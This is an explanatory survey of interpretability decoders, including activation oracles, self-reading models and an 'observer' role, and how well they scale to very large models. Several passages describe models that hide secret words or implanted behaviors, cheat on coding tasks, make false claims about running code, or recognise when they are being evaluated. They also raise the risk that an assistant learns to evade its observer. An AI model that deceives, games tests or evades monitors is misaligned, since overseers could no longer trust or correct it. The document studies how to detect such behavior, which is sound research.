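An early study of the effect of size used a strong model to explain much weaker ones. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward networks. GPT-4 read passages with a number beside each token showing how strongly the neuron had responded, but it received no vectors. It then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to, which the researchers graded with the simulator score.

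Since the explaining model only reads text, this method needs no translation between activation spaces. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university group's summary of the research, reports that explanation scores rose slowly as the explaining model grew but fell sharply as the model being explained grew. According to OpenAI's announcement, as reposted by AI Singapore (2024), the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans.

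These trends suggest that models become harder to explain faster than they become better at explaining. But the score also depends on the simulator, and a neuron in a larger model might respond to something so subtle that the simulator can't predict the neuron's activations even from a good description.

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. Bau Lab reports that in one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selected directions for their scores, so it may have favored those that are simple to describe over those that matter most in the model's computation.

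In the announcement, Leike, Wu and colleagues wrote that OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to find safety problems before and after releasing them. They said the method needed much more work before it could reveal behavior such as dishonesty. They also warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

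### Explanations from smaller models

Later work found that the explaining model doesn't have to be much stronger than the model it explains. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated metrics, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

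Costs have also fallen. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also found that the models' explanations were similar to those written by people.

Both projects explained fairly small models, so they don't show whether the drop in scores for larger subjects has gone away. They also describe what each neuron or feature responds to in general, so a researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer would still have to work out which of the many active features mattered. A decoder can address that question directly, but only if it can read the subject's activations.

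### Reading a stronger model with a weaker decoder

The clearest advantage of a small decoder is that it takes less compute to train. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) compares two decoders for Gemma-3-12B, with compute measured in GPU-hours for one pass through the training data.

| Decoder | Learning to reconstruct text | Learning to answer questions | Total | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
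| Gemma-3-12B | 7.1 | 26.5 | 33.6 | 1.600 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 1.659 |

The smaller decoder costs 57% less to train, but its perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) is about 6% higher ($e^{0.059} \approx 1.06$). This figure is approximate because the tokenizers differ.

The saving should grow with the size of the subject. The researchers run the subject once, save its activations and remove it from the processors' memory. After that, the compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of the decoder. Training a 4-billion-parameter decoder should therefore take only slightly more compute for a very large subject than for Gemma.

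However, each UAV adapter reads only one layer. Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, so training an adapter for each with a single pass would take nearly 700 GPU-hours. Researchers could choose a few layers instead, but a poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was only 6% accurate on activations from halfway through the subject model, compared with 41% on those from three quarters of the way through. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths tested was one quarter. Researchers would probably have to train several adapters for a new model to find a good layer.

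A more serious problem is that a weaker decoder may be unable to express what a stronger model represents. Suppose a strong model is checking a proof, and its activation represents the exact step that fails. A decoder that can't follow the proof may still report that the model has found an error. But if it can't distinguish one faulty step from another, the adapter has no suitable soft tokens to produce, and different errors lead to the same answer. That answer would be true but vague, and a researcher couldn't tell whether the cause was a weak decoder, poor training, or an activation that contained nothing more.

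More training could teach the decoder new distinctions, but only if the training data includes correct answers. For UAV, Qwen3-14B wrote the answers from texts of at most 64 tokens. Training answers are unreliable if the model writing them can't follow the subject's reasoning.

Natural language autoencoders could help detect the problem because they measure how much of an activation a description can reproduce. If descriptions from a weaker decoder reproduced much less than the subject's own descriptions did, the weaker decoder would probably be missing something, though the score wouldn't show what.

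UAV's experiments show that a model can read another with more parameters, but they may not include a decoder that is clearly weaker than its subject, so they don't establish that a weaker model can read a stronger one. The largest subject, Yi-1.5-34B, dates from 2024, while the 4-billion-parameter decoder dates from July 2025. Small models improved quickly over that period, so the decoder may be more capable than Yi at many tasks despite having about an eighth as many parameters.

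### Having the model read itself

A decoder that starts as a copy of the subject can represent the same concepts as the subject. Training one also takes fairly little compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to train an Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B, and 90 GPU-hours on newer H200s for Llama-3.3-70B. GPU-hours therefore rose about ninefold for a similar increase in parameters. Each oracle learned to read three depths of its subject without separate adapters. The 70B oracle used about as many GPU-hours as six passes of UAV's small decoder, though the two methods used different data and perhaps different hardware.

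The greater concern is that the oracle may share the subject's blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on ordinary models, then used them to examine copies that had learned to hide something. An investigator who suspects a newly trained model may have no ordinary version to start from. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that the oracle would then be trained on the suspect model itself.

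Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that each concealed a secret word. The oracles often became worse at reporting the word that had been present throughout their training, though they could still report words hidden by other models. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, so the failure came from how the oracle turned the activation into an answer.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar pattern with behaviors. They used versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, that favored Italian food or fixated on military submarines. They trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on a model with neither behavior. Each oracle then described the altered models' activations on ordinary prompts, and another language model tried to identify the unusual behavior from the descriptions.

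The Italian-food oracle often missed the preference for Italian food, but it detected the interest in submarines about as well as the neutral oracle did. The submarine oracle often missed the interest in submarines but not the preference for Italian food. In another test with versions of Gemma-2-9B that hide a word, oracles trained on those versions also did worse than one trained on the original model.

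Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they present as an intuition rather than a precise account. In simplified form, the activation for a text $x$ has three parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + d(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $q(x)$ is the trace of its preference for Italian food, and $d(x)$ is the part specific to the text. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the correct answers depend only on $d(x)$. If the trace appears throughout the training data, the oracle learns to ignore it along with the average. An oracle trained on a neutral model doesn't learn to ignore the trace, because its training data doesn't contain it.

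If this explanation is right, a decoder from another family might have the same blind spot, because its adapter would also train on activations that always contain the trace, with answers that never depend on it. Using a different model as the decoder would then provide less independence than it seems to. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test this.

They call their setup a worst case because the models used to train the oracles already showed the behavior fully. A weaker or occasional tendency might leave a less constant trace. The models were also small, so it isn't clear how severe the problem would be for an oracle trained on a frontier model.

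### Using an earlier version as the decoder

An earlier version of a model can serve as a decoder for the newer one if their activations are similar enough. The earlier version may predate the unwanted behavior, and researchers may already have examined it closely. Karvonen and colleagues relied on similar activations when they used their oracles, without further training, to read fine-tuned copies.

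In one test, the oracle received the difference between the original model's activations and those of a fine-tuned copy on the same prompt, which emphasizes what fine-tuning changed. One copy was fine-tuned on examples of risky financial advice, and the oracle identified this even when the prompt was unrelated. Across the models in this test, the oracle performed about as well as an earlier interpretability method that needs tuning for each task.

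The approach is harder to extend to a new generation of models. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of a model's representations, but a model trained from scratch learns its own, so an older model could read its activations only through a learned map or an adapter.

Such a map could remove what the researchers want to find. Suppose they fit it to reproduce the older model's activations on the same texts. If the newer model represents a distinction that the older model doesn't, preserving that distinction won't help the map predict the older model's activations, so the map may discard it. The older model would then receive something close to its own activations for the text. Training an adapter on answers could avoid this, but only if the answers required the new distinction.

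There may also be no suitable earlier version of the model without the behavior. Fornasiere and colleagues note that some behaviors emerge while a model is first learning to predict text, and others may develop gradually during later training. A very early checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) might lack the behavior, but its activations might differ too much from the final model's for an oracle trained on the checkpoint to read the final model. Fornasiere and colleagues leave this question open. Other researchers could test it with OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training.

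### Training a model to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* removes the need for a separate decoder. It adds a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B alongside the user and the assistant. A researcher can ask the observer, for example, whether the assistant ran the code it claimed to have run. The observer shares the assistant's weights, so it can use the model's internal processing of the conversation as well as the words. The assistant never sees these questions or the observer's answers.

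In the first stage of training, the observer learns to answer two kinds of questions. The first kind is about what the assistant will do, and the researchers get the correct answers by sampling five responses to the same prompt. The second kind is about a response the assistant gave under an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The observer sees the response but not the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the questions and answers.

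In the second stage, the observer learns to reason before it answers. In one task, it predicts the probability $p$ that a behavior would occur if someone edited the prompt. If the behavior appears in a share $q$ of the assistant's responses, the penalty is essentially $(p-q)^2$. Throughout both stages, additional training keeps the assistant close to its original behavior.

The study compares the observer with other ways of detecting misconduct. The tests cover flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about running code or being human, and estimates that shift in response to irrelevant information about values. The scores below are AUROC for answers without written reasoning.

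| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

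The observer's lead was largest on flattery and shifted estimates, but it did slightly worse than the best alternative on lying under pressure. Its advantage over outside models disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering. The observer then scored 0.823, and GLM-5.3, a much larger model that only read the conversation, scored 0.822. The paper suggests that the observer's score fell mainly because it had to state a single probability, a coarser measure than the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

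For the newest models, the most useful part of this approach may be that researchers can check a prediction by running the assistant, so they don't need a stronger model that can already interpret it. They still need a judge that can recognize the behavior in the assistant's responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 can identify a reply that sounds like a pirate, but detecting a deliberate flaw in an advanced proof would be much harder.

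The training also rewards the observer for predicting visible behavior. The paper acknowledges that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behavior well without learning to report internal states that never affect that behavior. None of the tests used a model with a hidden objective added through further fine-tuning, which would have tested this more directly. All the results come from a single 27-billion-parameter model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 examples.

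The observer isn't fully independent of the assistant. Training the observer also changed the assistant, raising the AUROC for asking the assistant directly from 0.776 to 0.892. An assistant that had learned to deceive might also make the observer less reliable. The paper recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

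### From test models to the frontier

Anthropic has already used self-decoding on one of its frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, using natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations during a pre-release audit. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated when it hadn't said so. Anthropic presents these findings as case studies and checked them with other methods.

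It also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned. These agents did better than agents using the comparison methods and could succeed without access to the model's training data. These results are a good reason to think decoders can provide useful leads on very capable models. But the results come from the model's developer, and the audit can't show how many problems the descriptions missed.

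More varied training is also a promising way to improve decoders. Karvonen and colleagues gradually added more varied tasks to their oracles' training, and the full mixture gave the highest score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. This approach doesn't require a stronger decoder, so it remains possible for the newest models.

The engineering also looks manageable. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a system that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The system applied established interpretability techniques to the model in a single overnight run.

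Open models have since become larger still. According to Willison (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Like many large models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 104 billion according to Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*. Both counts matter when comparing it with the subjects in published tests:

| Subject | Decoder | Kimi K3's total parameters, relative to the subject | Kimi K3's parameters per token, relative to the subject |
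|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | A copy of itself | 40 times as many | 1.5 times as many |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 82 times as many | 3 times as many |

Some public research targets even larger models, such as Transluce's work on scaling Activation Oracles to trillion-parameter models. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish model sizes, so outsiders can't calculate the gap for them.

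If the compute needed to train an Activation Oracle kept rising in proportion to model size, training one for Kimi K3 would take about 130 H200-hours based on the parameters it uses per token, or about 3,600 based on its total parameters. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the compute needed to train such a model. However, the weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require about a dozen H200s.

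Size and cost therefore seem less of an obstacle than accuracy. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles already give vague or invented answers about ordinary models. Researchers can often catch these errors because they understand the task or planted the secret themselves. But if a model reasons better than the researchers investigating it, they may not know which answers to doubt.
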